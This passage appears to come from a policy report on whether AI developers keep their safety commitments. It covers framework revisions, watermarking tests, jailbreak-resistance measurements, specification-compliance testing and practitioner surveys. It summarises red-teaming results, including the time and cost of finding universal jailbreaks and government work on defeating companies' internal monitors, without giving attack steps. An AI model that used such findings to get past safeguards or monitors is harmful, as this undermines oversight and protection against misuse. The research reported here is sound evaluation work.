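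The old promise was also less firm than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund say the policy had always contained an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version was much broader and would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

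OpenAI introduced a similar clause in April 2025 and disclosed it in its changelog. The clause lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities, the upper levels of OpenAI's scale, without comparable protections. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, added a provision that lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

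The same Google DeepMind revision made a threshold for AI research vaguer. The earlier wording referred to progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates, while the new wording refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels.

Meta's change is harder to classify. Its earlier framework barred the release of a high-risk model and called for mitigations that would reduce the risk to a moderate level. Its April 2026 framework allows release once Meta has implemented and validated such mitigations, and requires strong evidence that they withstand attacks. Meta could arguably have released a model under either version once it had reduced the risk. Zhu counts the change as a weakening but notes that it also strengthens the framework in some respects. The changelog entry gives no reason for the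 change.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described the changes at all four companies as "moving the goalposts", according to Axios. The phrase best fits Anthropic, which replaced an explicit promise to pause with one that applies only in certain competitive conditions.

### What a lower promise does to the two gaps

Anthropic's version 3.0 is unusual in having a table that lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. The first column roughly corresponds to the stated controls (S), and the second is Anthropic's own estimate of the controls that safety requires (R).

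In the row for AI systems that dramatically accelerate research, the recommendation is protection against theft roughly in line with RAND's Security Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as a defence against state-level attackers. Anthropic's own plan is more modest. It includes ambitious security research projects and comprehensive logs of critical development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. Under the old policy, Anthropic had itself committed to the stronger security standard.

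If Anthropic now reached this threshold without Level 4 security, it would not be breaking its promise, so the implementation gap would be smaller than under the old policy. But the model's weights would be just as easy to steal, so the adequacy gap would be the same.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended its share prospectus on 10 November 2026 to say that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

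Under version 3.0, meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to pause, because whether it must pause also depends on its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's IPO prospectus discusses possible further policy updates "to keep humans in control of frontier model development", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*.

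The new policy could still make the adequacy gap easier to see. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, giving its view of the overall danger from its models and its reasons for continuing. It has said these reports will address differences between its current safeguards and its recommendations for the industry, which would amount to publishing an estimate of its own adequacy gap. But Anthropic's executives decide whether the assessment is adequate, and the policy guarantees an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information.

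### The case for promising less

Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about version 3.0 but came to think that dropping the pause commitment was the best of Anthropic's options. The company could have kept its promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause later, but it would then have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could admit that it was unlikely to pause and offer other measures instead. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that won't be followed.

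The old rules may also have discouraged companies from being candid about their models' capabilities. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means expensive safeguards or a halt to development, a company has a reason not to declare it. Removing the penalty makes an honest assessment easier. Anthropic's November announcement is consistent with this, although a company about to sell shares to the public has other reasons to disclose such capabilities.

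Williams and Freund also stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It still commits to the ASL-3 protections it activated in May 2025, which include filters for content related to chemical and biological weapons. The revision weakened promises about stronger safeguards for future models, so it did not immediately change the company's systems or the controls on them.

This defence is weaker if an ambitious promise leads a company to build controls it would not have built otherwise. Anthropic itself credits the old policy with this effect, saying that complying with the ASL-3 standard led it to develop increasingly accurate filters. An ambitious promise that a company only partly keeps may therefore leave its systems better protected than a modest one it keeps completely.

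Dropping a promise can also affect other companies. Williams and Freund worry that developers who modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a thezvi blog post on the revision, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless.

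Anthropic hopes that its new Frontier Safety Roadmap will create the pressure that its old commitments did. The Roadmap lists public goals that the company says are not hard commitments. One goal was to develop an internal method for getting past its filters on chemical and biological weapons that works at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty. Anthropic set this goal in February 2026, with a target date of January 2027 and "moderate confidence" of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed the goal on 6 October.

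This is some evidence that non-binding goals can produce working controls. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and it might have wanted better testing of filters anyway. A goal that delayed a profitable release would be a harder test.

The company's chief executive no longer presents pausing as a realistic option. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. He still wants development to slow, and proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law that applied to every developer would address the collective action problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy.

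### What the law now fixes

Existing law mostly regulates how developers make and revise their promises, and leaves them to decide much of what to promise. California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines for developers that violate their own frameworks. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A promise therefore has some legal force while it remains in the framework, but the developer can remove it.

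Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must review their frameworks at least every twelve months. For each update, they must write a changelog stating how and why the framework changed, and they must send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The regulator can therefore compare every version, even when the public has to rely on the company's summary.

Zhu argues that both regimes require the wrong thing. A company can justify a revision in general terms without listing the promises it has weakened, so Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. The strict silent revision rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB-53 took effect and 67% for the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had, but the rates don't suggest that it made companies' accounts more complete.

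xAI's June 2026 revision could test the existing duty under SB-53 to publish a justification for material modifications. The revision contained 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and Zhu found no published justification for it. This doesn't establish a violation, because SB-53 does not define a material modification and xAI may have published a justification that Zhu missed.

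Companies can also divide their promises between documents. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic moved its security-audit commitments to the compliance framework, in looser wording, and did not mention the move in its account of the revision. The framework has a changelog, but Anthropic has removed the first three versions from the website that hosts it, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them. If regulators enforce only the framework, promises that appear only in the voluntary policy will have no legal force.

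The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed on 29 September 2026, is weaker than either regime. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it also advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with employee-like access. These measures could help establish which controls a company actually has. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026). President Trump called it "morally binding", but a company would not be fined for abandoning it.

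## Testing whether promised controls work in deployed systems

A developer can leave a promise unchanged in every revision of its framework without building the control, or it can build one that doesn't work. Documents rarely show this, so some researchers test the systems. They generate an image and look for the watermark, or try to get past a filter and record how long it takes. Researchers can also find controls this way that a company never announced, which scoring based on disclosures would count as absent.

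### Marks on AI-generated images

Companies scored higher on watermarking than on any other White House commitment, but that score was based on documents. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested images from 50 widely used image generators for two kinds of marking. The first is a machine-readable mark, which software can detect in the file's metadata (text that travels with the image) or as an invisible pattern in the pixels. The second is a visible label, such as a logo.

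Forty of the systems came from searches for "AI image generation", mostly in Google Search and Apple's App Store. The other ten were popular models and apps on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The researchers asked each system for at least two images, one of a PhD student and one deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused to make the Trump image, they asked for a fake photograph of a flood in Maastricht. They then checked the files' metadata, ran the available watermark detectors, and read each system's documentation and any public code.

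Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) had a machine-readable mark, though five of these marked only some of their images. Nine systems (18%) offered a visible label. The paper's abstract gives 8% for labels, which matches the four systems whose labels users could not remove. Twenty-four systems had neither kind of marking.

| How the system gets its model | Systems | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
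|---|---|---|---|
| The company uses its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| The company pays for access to another developer's model | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| The model runs on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| The company puts its own brand on a model it does not name | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 19 | 9 |

Five of the systems belong to companies that signed the White House pledges: ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Firefly (Adobe), Bing Image Creator (Microsoft) and DreamStudio (Stability AI). All five had machine-readable marks. Most of the unmarked systems came from companies that had made no pledge to the White House, so the 38% reflects the adequacy gap more than the implementation gap.

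The marks were often missing when someone other than the developer ran the model. Stability AI marked images from its own product, DreamStudio, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no mark on images from the company's models running on Hugging Face. A company can therefore keep its promise in its own product while other people use the same model without the control.

Many of the marks were also weak. Twelve systems used metadata, which anyone can delete and which social media platforms often remove when people share an image. Five of these followed C2PA, an industry standard that adds a cryptographic signature. The signature shows whether someone has altered the metadata but doesn't stop them from deleting it. Only eight systems used an invisible watermark, which is part of the picture itself.

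Six of those eight watermarks appeared nowhere in the companies' documentation. The researchers found them by running a detector for an open-source watermarking tool that two major model developers use.

Visible labels may be rare for commercial reasons. Three companies labelled images from the free version of their product but removed the label for paying customers. Rijsbosch and colleagues think that companies with their own models avoid labels because they make the product less attractive, not because they are expensive or hard to add. Some of these companies refused to produce the Trump image at all, which is a different control against the same harm.

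The 38% could be too low, because the researchers may have missed watermarks that have no public detector. It could also be too high, because their scoring rule accepted a statement in the documentation as evidence of a mark. They took the images directly from the generators, so their figures don't measure how many people would see a label on a social network, which may strip the metadata that the label depends on.

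The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required marking from August 2026. Providers of image generators must make their output detectable as artificial, and companies that deploy them must disclose deepfakes. Fines can reach EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The study dates from 2025, so a system that left its images unmarked was not yet breaking these rules.

The duties apply to finished systems, not the models inside them, so a small app developer may have to add a watermark that the model's developer could have built in more robustly. Enforcement may also be difficult, since only three of the 40 systems outside Hugging Face had a provider listed in an EU country. But Rijsbosch and colleagues have published their detection tool, so anyone could retest the same systems to see whether marking increased after the law took effect.

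### Safeguards in ordinary use and under attack

Misuse safeguards are controls that stop people from getting harmful help from a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate programs that monitor conversations and block harmful answers. In most systems, these safeguards now work well when nobody is trying to defeat them.

One test is AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation, and rates systems on a five-tier scale from "poor" to "excellent". According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the leading systems rated at least "good" in ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large were "very good" with external filters, and Microsoft's Phi 4 was "very good" without them, though all three are older models.

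A second AILuminate benchmark, still in beta, uses adversarial prompts designed to bypass safeguards. Nearly every system's score fell, in some cases by a full tier or more. MLCommons identifies the systems in this test only by number, so outsiders can't tell which developers' safeguards worked best or compare the results with each developer's commitments.

Stanford HAI also reports results from HELM Safety, a set of tests covering matters such as social bias, self-harm and harassment. Most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, while models from 2023 scored lower. This is progress, but so many scores are near the maximum that the tests can hardly distinguish between recent models.

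### How much work it takes to defeat a safeguard

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that month, gives the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, which is one that works across a range of malicious requests. This time matters because a safeguard that takes a week to break will stop many more people than one that takes ten minutes.

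It had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. But jailbreaking had come to require much more work. For requests about biological misuse, its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading system and more than seven hours to defeat another released six months later. They used a publicly known weakness against the first but had to develop a new attack for the second.

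That roughly fortyfold increase is strong evidence that a control improved between generations of models. The institute attributes such progress to additional layers of protection and faster repairs when someone finds a weakness. However, the comparison involves only two systems, which the institute doesn't name, so they may come from different developers. The institute also tested them on one of the most heavily defended subjects, and it often found safeguards on other subjects much easier to get past.

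Cybersecurity is one of those other subjects. In spring 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Even direct testing can leave outsiders unsure how well the safeguards work in the version customers use if the developer changes the product after the test.

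OpenAI reports further improvement since then. In its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure the model's own refusals, and OpenAI has other safeguards that might catch requests the model does not refuse. The company has also put far more computing into looking for weaknesses. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip, or about 80 years, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks.

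An outside test supports part of this. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. To count, an attack had to succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

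| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who makes little effort, and FAR.AI held back some of its attacks. For some models, an attacker with expertise would find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 figure is compatible with the UK institute's record of defeating every system, because the institute uses specialists who can spend hours on one model.

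The best safeguards are getting stronger, but some companies are far behind. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known type, and that other developers already use defences against it. Easy jailbreaks in 2026 therefore show that some companies have not installed the defences their competitors use, not that the industry is unable to build adequate safeguards.

FAR.AI's results don't establish whether those companies broke a promise, because it measures models against a minimum standard that it built from defences already in use rather than against each developer's commitments. If a developer promises "safeguards" in its framework without saying how much resistance they must offer, it could keep that promise with a safeguard that costs $58 to defeat.

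The UK institute's results also bear on the premise that controls get harder to build as models become more capable. In a comparison based on a public hacking competition, the institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute concludes that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into it.

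Attackers are improving too. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, defeating a safeguard could take fewer expert hours even if the safeguard itself doesn't change.

A jailbreak can also succeed without leading to a crime. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of steps and that its safeguards place barriers along the whole chain. The institute similarly cautions that its biology results don't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. The results do show whether one barrier, the model's refusal, held, so they can test a developer's promise that its model will refuse.

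### Models against their own rulebooks

Many developers publish rules for how their models should behave. These rules are a commitment, and the training meant to make the model follow them is the control. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) proposes as a minimum standard that a model should consistently follow its developer's specification, as judged by another of the developer's own models.

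Their automated test has three steps. Suppose a specification tells the model to admit when it doesn't know something.

1. The program extracts this rule from the specification as a separate statement.
2. It writes prompts designed to test the rule, such as a question about the number of deaths in a battle for which no records survive.
3. The model answers, and a judge model from the same developer decides whether the answer follows the rule.

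Ahmed and colleagues use "three-way consistency" to mean agreement between the specification, the answers and the judge. They tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements and found gaps of up to 20%.

This is one of the most direct measurements of an implementation gap for AI behaviour, because the developer wrote the promise and built both the model and the judge. The developer would struggle to dismiss a bad result as a hostile reviewer's opinion, or to claim that it had promised something else.

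The developer's judge may, however, have the same blind spots as the model. If a model breaks a rule in 20 of 100 answers and the judge misses half of those violations, the test will report a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. The judge can also reject acceptable answers, which would make the gap look larger than it is. People would have to check a sample of the judge's decisions to find out which error is more common.

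An average across many rules can hide a serious failure. Suppose a program tests 100 rules equally often, and a model always breaks five and always follows the others. It will score 95% overall, even if one of the five broken rules forbids it to help with weapons. The prompts also target particular rules, so a failure rate of 20% doesn't mean that one in five ordinary conversations breaks the specification.

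In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced a narrower test, RealityTest, which examines whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when someone asks. The benchmark covers five languages, in text and speech. Its questions are based on how real users try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, which makes them somewhat less artificial than computer-written prompts. But it examines only one kind of behaviour, and a researcher would still have to check what each developer had promised about it.

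Repeating a SpecEval test on each new model could reveal a trend, provided researchers kept using the same statements, including any the developer later deleted.

### Controls behind the product

All of these tests examine systems that customers can use, but developers also run new models internally before releasing them. Several of the failures described later happened during evaluations, before any customer was involved. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it introduced stricter isolation, encryption for saved copies of the model, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment evaluation that the model must pass before internal use. Testers cannot confirm any of these controls by sending prompts to the finished product.

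Outsiders can test internal controls if developers give them access. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described how one of its teams had been trying to defeat the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. Such work could establish whether a promised monitor is running and what it misses.

Prompting a model cannot test whether its weights are secure, because the model gives the same answers whether its server is well guarded or easy to break into. To test the security, someone would have to try to steal the weights with the company's permission, or inspect its systems.

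The possibility of weight theft also limits what a good jailbreak result can prove. Someone who steals the weights escapes the filters and monitoring, and can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, as the UK AI Security Institute notes is true of openly released weights. A filter that costs $14,000 to defeat therefore provides little protection if the weights are worth more to a thief than they cost to steal.

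Developers could instead try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training data. The UK AI Security Institute tested this in open-weight models for biology and reported in October 2026 that it was effective and selective. But the protection might not survive further training by someone who has the weights.

A test of today's model also can't establish that the same safeguard will be strong enough for the next one. If a safeguard costs $14,000 to defeat and the model behind it could help a criminal steal $5,000, attacking the safeguard isn't worth the money. If the next model could help steal $500,000, the same safeguard would no longer deter the criminal, even though its test score would be the same.

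Strong safeguards on the leading models may still be valuable because they give defenders time. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know that a dangerous capability exists but criminals can't yet use it cheaply. The buffer shrinks as similar capabilities reach models with weaker protection. In July 2026, the institute estimated that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A safeguard on a closed model may therefore give defenders less time than it did a year earlier, even if it has become harder to defeat.

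## Surveys, interviews and an experiment with practitioners

Testing an AI system can show that a promised control is missing, but it rarely shows why. The people who build and manage these systems are better placed to explain the reasons, and researchers have studied them through surveys, interviews and at least one controlled experiment. Some of this work also covers organisations that the scorecards leave out, such as banks and healthcare companies that mostly use AI rather than develop it.

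### What organisations report about themselves

The AI Index has twice included a survey of organisations run jointly with the consulting firm McKinsey. According to Stanford HAI, the share with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. "Responsible AI" is the usual business term for practices meant to make AI systems safe, fair and reliable.

The surveys that McKinsey dates 2025 and 2026 had somewhat different respondents. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes the first group as more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, working in law, engineering, finance and other fields. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* describes the second as about 500 organisations, surveyed between December 2025 and January 2026, with respondents who were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or investment. The AI Index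 survey has no responses from China.

Samples of this size would rarely differ by more than about four percentage points by chance, so the 13-point fall is probably not due to chance. But organisations that employ someone to govern AI are more likely to have a policy on it, so if the second survey reached more of them, that explains part of the fall.

The figure also gives little information about what the policies contain. It comes from a question about the effects of responsible-AI policies, where "Have not implemented RAI policies" was one answer option. An organisation with a one-page statement of values and one with detailed rules for every release could both truthfully leave that option unticked.

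McKinsey also gives each organisation a maturity score. At level 1 an organisation has developed basic practices, at level 2 it is integrating them, at level 3 it has all the necessary practices in place, and at level 4 its programme is comprehensive and proactive. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3. McKinsey added a part on controls for AI agents to the second survey, but organisations scored poorly on it, so the addition is unlikely to explain the rise. Only about 30% of organisations reached level 3 in strategy, governance or agent controls.

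Small regional changes are less certain. McKinsey scored the United States at 2.4 in the first survey, while Stanford HAI reports 2.1 for North America in the same survey and 2.2 in the next.

Organisations with an AI-specific governance role or an internal audit and ethics team in charge averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those where nobody was clearly accountable. Having an owner may help, or organisations that take the subject seriously may be more likely both to appoint one and to score well. According to Stanford HAI's summary, AI-specific governance roles "grew 17%", but its chart shows that the share of organisations giving such a role primary responsibility rose from 14% to 17%.

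### Risks that organisations recognise and risks they mitigate

The survey comes closest to technical controls when it asks which risks an organisation considers relevant and which it actively mitigates. McKinsey concludes that mitigation lags awareness for nearly every risk. The lag nevertheless shrank between the two surveys for 11 of the 13 risks that appeared in both. These are some of the figures that Stanford HAI published:

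| Risk | Considered relevant, 2024 → 2025 | Actively mitigated, 2024 → 2025 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% → 74% | 55% → 71% | 5 → 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 66% → 72% | 53% → 61% | 13 → 11 |
| Infringing intellectual property | 57% → 51% | 38% → 40% | 19 → 11 |
| Personal privacy | 60% → 54% | 46% → 44% | 14 → 10 |
| Equity and fairness | 34% → 30% | 29% → 22% | 5 → 8 |
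| Autonomous or unintended actions | new → 44% | new → 29% | new → 15 |

A smaller difference does not always mean more mitigation. For privacy, the difference shrank because fewer respondents considered the risk relevant, while mitigation fell slightly. The same happened for four other risks, with mitigation flat or down. Fewer than a quarter of respondents said in 2025 that they were working on fairness, although it is among the values that AI ethics principles mention most.

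The largest difference in 2025 concerned systems that act on their own in unintended ways. This item was new, so it has no trend yet, but the result fits McKinsey's finding that security and risk concerns are the most common obstacle to using AI agents at full scale.

These differences understate how many organisations fail to mitigate a risk they consider relevant, because some respondents mitigate risks that they don't consider relevant. In 2024, 9% were mitigating risks to physical safety but only 6% called them relevant. For inaccuracy in 2025, the share that considered the risk relevant but didn't mitigate it could be from 3% (the difference in the table) to 29% (the share that did not report mitigating it).

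The comparison is therefore a rough version of the adequacy gap, with respondents judging for themselves which risks matter.

### Why more policies can widen the implementation gap

An organisation with no policy has promised nothing, so it has no implementation gap. When it adopts its first policy, it usually promises more than it can build at once, and a gap appears even if its systems are better protected than before.

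Suppose 100 organisations each need ten controls. In the first year, 76 have policies committing them to all ten and have built six each. The other 24 have no policy and two controls each. In the second year, the only change is that 13 of those 24 adopt the same policy and go from two controls each to four.

| Invented example | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with a policy | 76 | 89 |
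| Controls promised | 760 | 890 |
| Promised controls in place | 456 | 508 |
| Implementation gap | 304 (40%) | 382 (43%) |
| All controls in place | 504 | 530 |
| Adequacy gap | 496 | 470 |

The organisations have 26 more controls than before, and the adequacy gap has narrowed. But the implementation gap has widened by count and as a percentage, because the newcomers promised 130 controls and had only 52 in place. The fall from 24% to 11% may have had this effect, though the survey didn't collect data on what each policy promised.

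There is some evidence that companies can look readier for responsible AI in their structures, processes and frameworks than in what they do. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) reports this finding from a study of responsible-AI maturity by Reuel and colleagues.

### How self-report affects the answers

People who govern AI at a company are largely assessing their own work when they answer McKinsey's questions, so they have a reason to be generous. They may also assume that a rule they wrote is in use. The phrase "actively mitigate" is loose enough to cover both a tested filter and a slide in a training course.

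Baldwin and colleagues surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024 and found differences between roles. They recruited participants through online forums and Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, so their sample included testers, developers and security staff as well as managers. People in oversight roles generally reported more familiarity with most AI ethics principles. Security and privacy staff mainly relied on traditional measures such as encryption and access control, and paid less attention to other aspects of AI ethics. A survey of managers alone may therefore make an organisation look more consistent than it is.

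Self-reports can also make matters look worse than they are. Among organisations that had experienced an AI incident, the share calling their own response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. They may have handled incidents less well, or learned enough to judge themselves more harshly. The sample is also small. Only 8% of organisations reported any incident, about 40 in the second survey, so ten percentage points amount to about four organisations.

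McKinsey also reports that organisations spending $25 million or more on responsible AI are far more likely to see material benefits from AI, and calls such spending "a key enabler of sustained value creation". But organisations that already profit from AI can afford to spend more on governing it, so the survey can't show that the spending led to the benefits.

### How ethics workers lose to the launch date

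Interviews can show how one person made a recommendation and another ignored it. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI workers at technology companies. The study predates the White House pledges and most of the controls described earlier, so its details describe an earlier period.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people. Many declined, often because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four participants refused to be recorded. Those who took part may have been unusually frustrated, or unusually secure in their jobs.

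Most said that engineers and product managers welcomed them, but teams resisted recommendations that threatened a launch. "Sam" (all names in the study are pseudonyms) recalled teams replying that they had no time and had to get to launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and they often consulted the ethics team only after training the model, when changes were hardest to make.

Company metrics were a second obstacle. "James", an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a product alone than by slowing it down. He never saw strong enough evidence. Engineers who received tools for measuring fairness asked whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them.

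Frequent reorganisations then broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on. James had three bosses in three months.

Because these workers had little formal authority, they depended on persuasion. "Kate" avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. This sometimes worked, but whether a problem got fixed depended on who happened to be on the team. Raising a problem was also risky. "Dave" started the AI ethics work at one company but left because he expected to become the whistleblower if something went wrong, and he saw no protection for himself. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups.

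The interview with "Siva", a director who did not work on ethics, also shows what a survey can miss. He had never consulted his company's fairness team, and said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed". On a questionnaire, his answers would have suggested that such problems were rare, but academics had repeatedly criticised the part of the company where he worked for racial bias in its algorithms.

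Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) write in a policy summary, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, that relatively few companies have "institutionalized meaningful change". Twenty-five interviews can't establish how many companies have done so, but they better support the summary's recommendation that regulation should protect ethics workers and give leaders a reason to listen to them.

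### Several points of loss instead of one gap

*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) examines AI systems for combating human trafficking, a field where organisations exist to do good. If launch dates and revenue fully explained the problem, it should mostly disappear there. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people involved in these systems, including police officers, software developers, researchers, and staff of civil society organisations. The systems ranged from tools that search online data for signs of exploitation to a chatbot for potential victims.

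Nearly all the interviewees were committed to AI ethics, but ethical concerns still did not reach the finished systems. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that a single gap between principle and practice describes this poorly, because a concern can disappear at any of several points. They group these points into four stages: perception, judgement, situated action and socio-technical materialisation (what ends up in the system and the routines around it). The letters in the table are their labels for interviewees.

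| Stage | How the concern is lost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Nobody recognises it | A searched visa, travel and financial records for patterns. Asked whether this could lead to racial profiling, A had little to say. |
| Judgement | Something else outweighs it | E thought that protecting personal data "at all costs" hindered investigations. |
| Action | The person lacks the means to act | D wanted to work alongside the future users of a tool for detecting forced labour at sea, but had no money, contacts or mandate for it. |
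| Action | The person leaves it to somebody else | L, a developer, considered ethics the responsibility of whoever applies the technology. |
| Materialisation | The system addresses only part of it | E checked data for bias and accuracy, but these checks did not ask whether the data should have been collected. |
| Materialisation | The improved system goes unused | K built a model of vulnerability centred on protecting people, and few adopted it. |
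| Materialisation | The system does not last | F described tools that ended after staff left. |

The remedy depends on where the loss occurs. Ethics training might have helped A but not D, who already knew what to do. Do-Ngoc and Carmel want organisations to address losses of judgement by recording whose interests they put first and why. They recommend addressing losses at the last stage by reviewing what designers left out and making someone responsible for maintenance.

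The first example is also the least certain. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interpret A's reply ("I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry") as a sign that A had difficulty seeing the concern, but A may have seen it and preferred not to discuss it with a researcher.

Some concerns did become controls. N's organisation designed its chatbot assuming that an abuser might be watching the user's screen. The chatbot requires no account, collects no IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a button for leaving quickly. B's team decided not to collect photographs of workers, although frontline staff wanted to use them to tell apart people with similar names. Studies that look for filters or watermarks could easily miss safeguards that consist of not collecting data.

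B credited the "luxury of time" at a research institute. Experience in more than one profession and a mandate to refuse also helped. G, for example, could keep data on assisted victims from the police because G's unit was responsible for protection.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel go further and object to the idea of a gap, arguing that people work out what a principle means while building the system. This is persuasive for broad principles such as privacy, which N took to mean leaving no trace of a user and E took to mean handling data lawfully. It is less persuasive for a commitment to pause training at a defined threshold, because most of the meaning is settled in advance.

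The scheme also fits the technology companies that Ali and colleagues studied. Siva didn't perceive a problem, Sam's colleagues put the launch first, Dave lacked the authority to stop a product, and reorganisations interrupted work that had begun. But Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on what people told them and did not watch anyone build a system. Their sample includes no trafficking survivors and is too small and varied to show how common each kind of loss is.

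### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

Interviewees can be wrong about what influenced them. An experiment can isolate one influence by changing it for only some participants. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) used this method to test the influence of the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that intends its code to guide ethical decisions.

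The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. McNamara and colleagues randomly selected about half of them, told them that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

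Everyone then responded to 11 short scenarios by choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". The researchers took most of the scenarios from real questions on a programmers' forum and the rest from an earlier study of business students. Topics included collecting user data, honesty towards customers and the duty to report a problem. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test.

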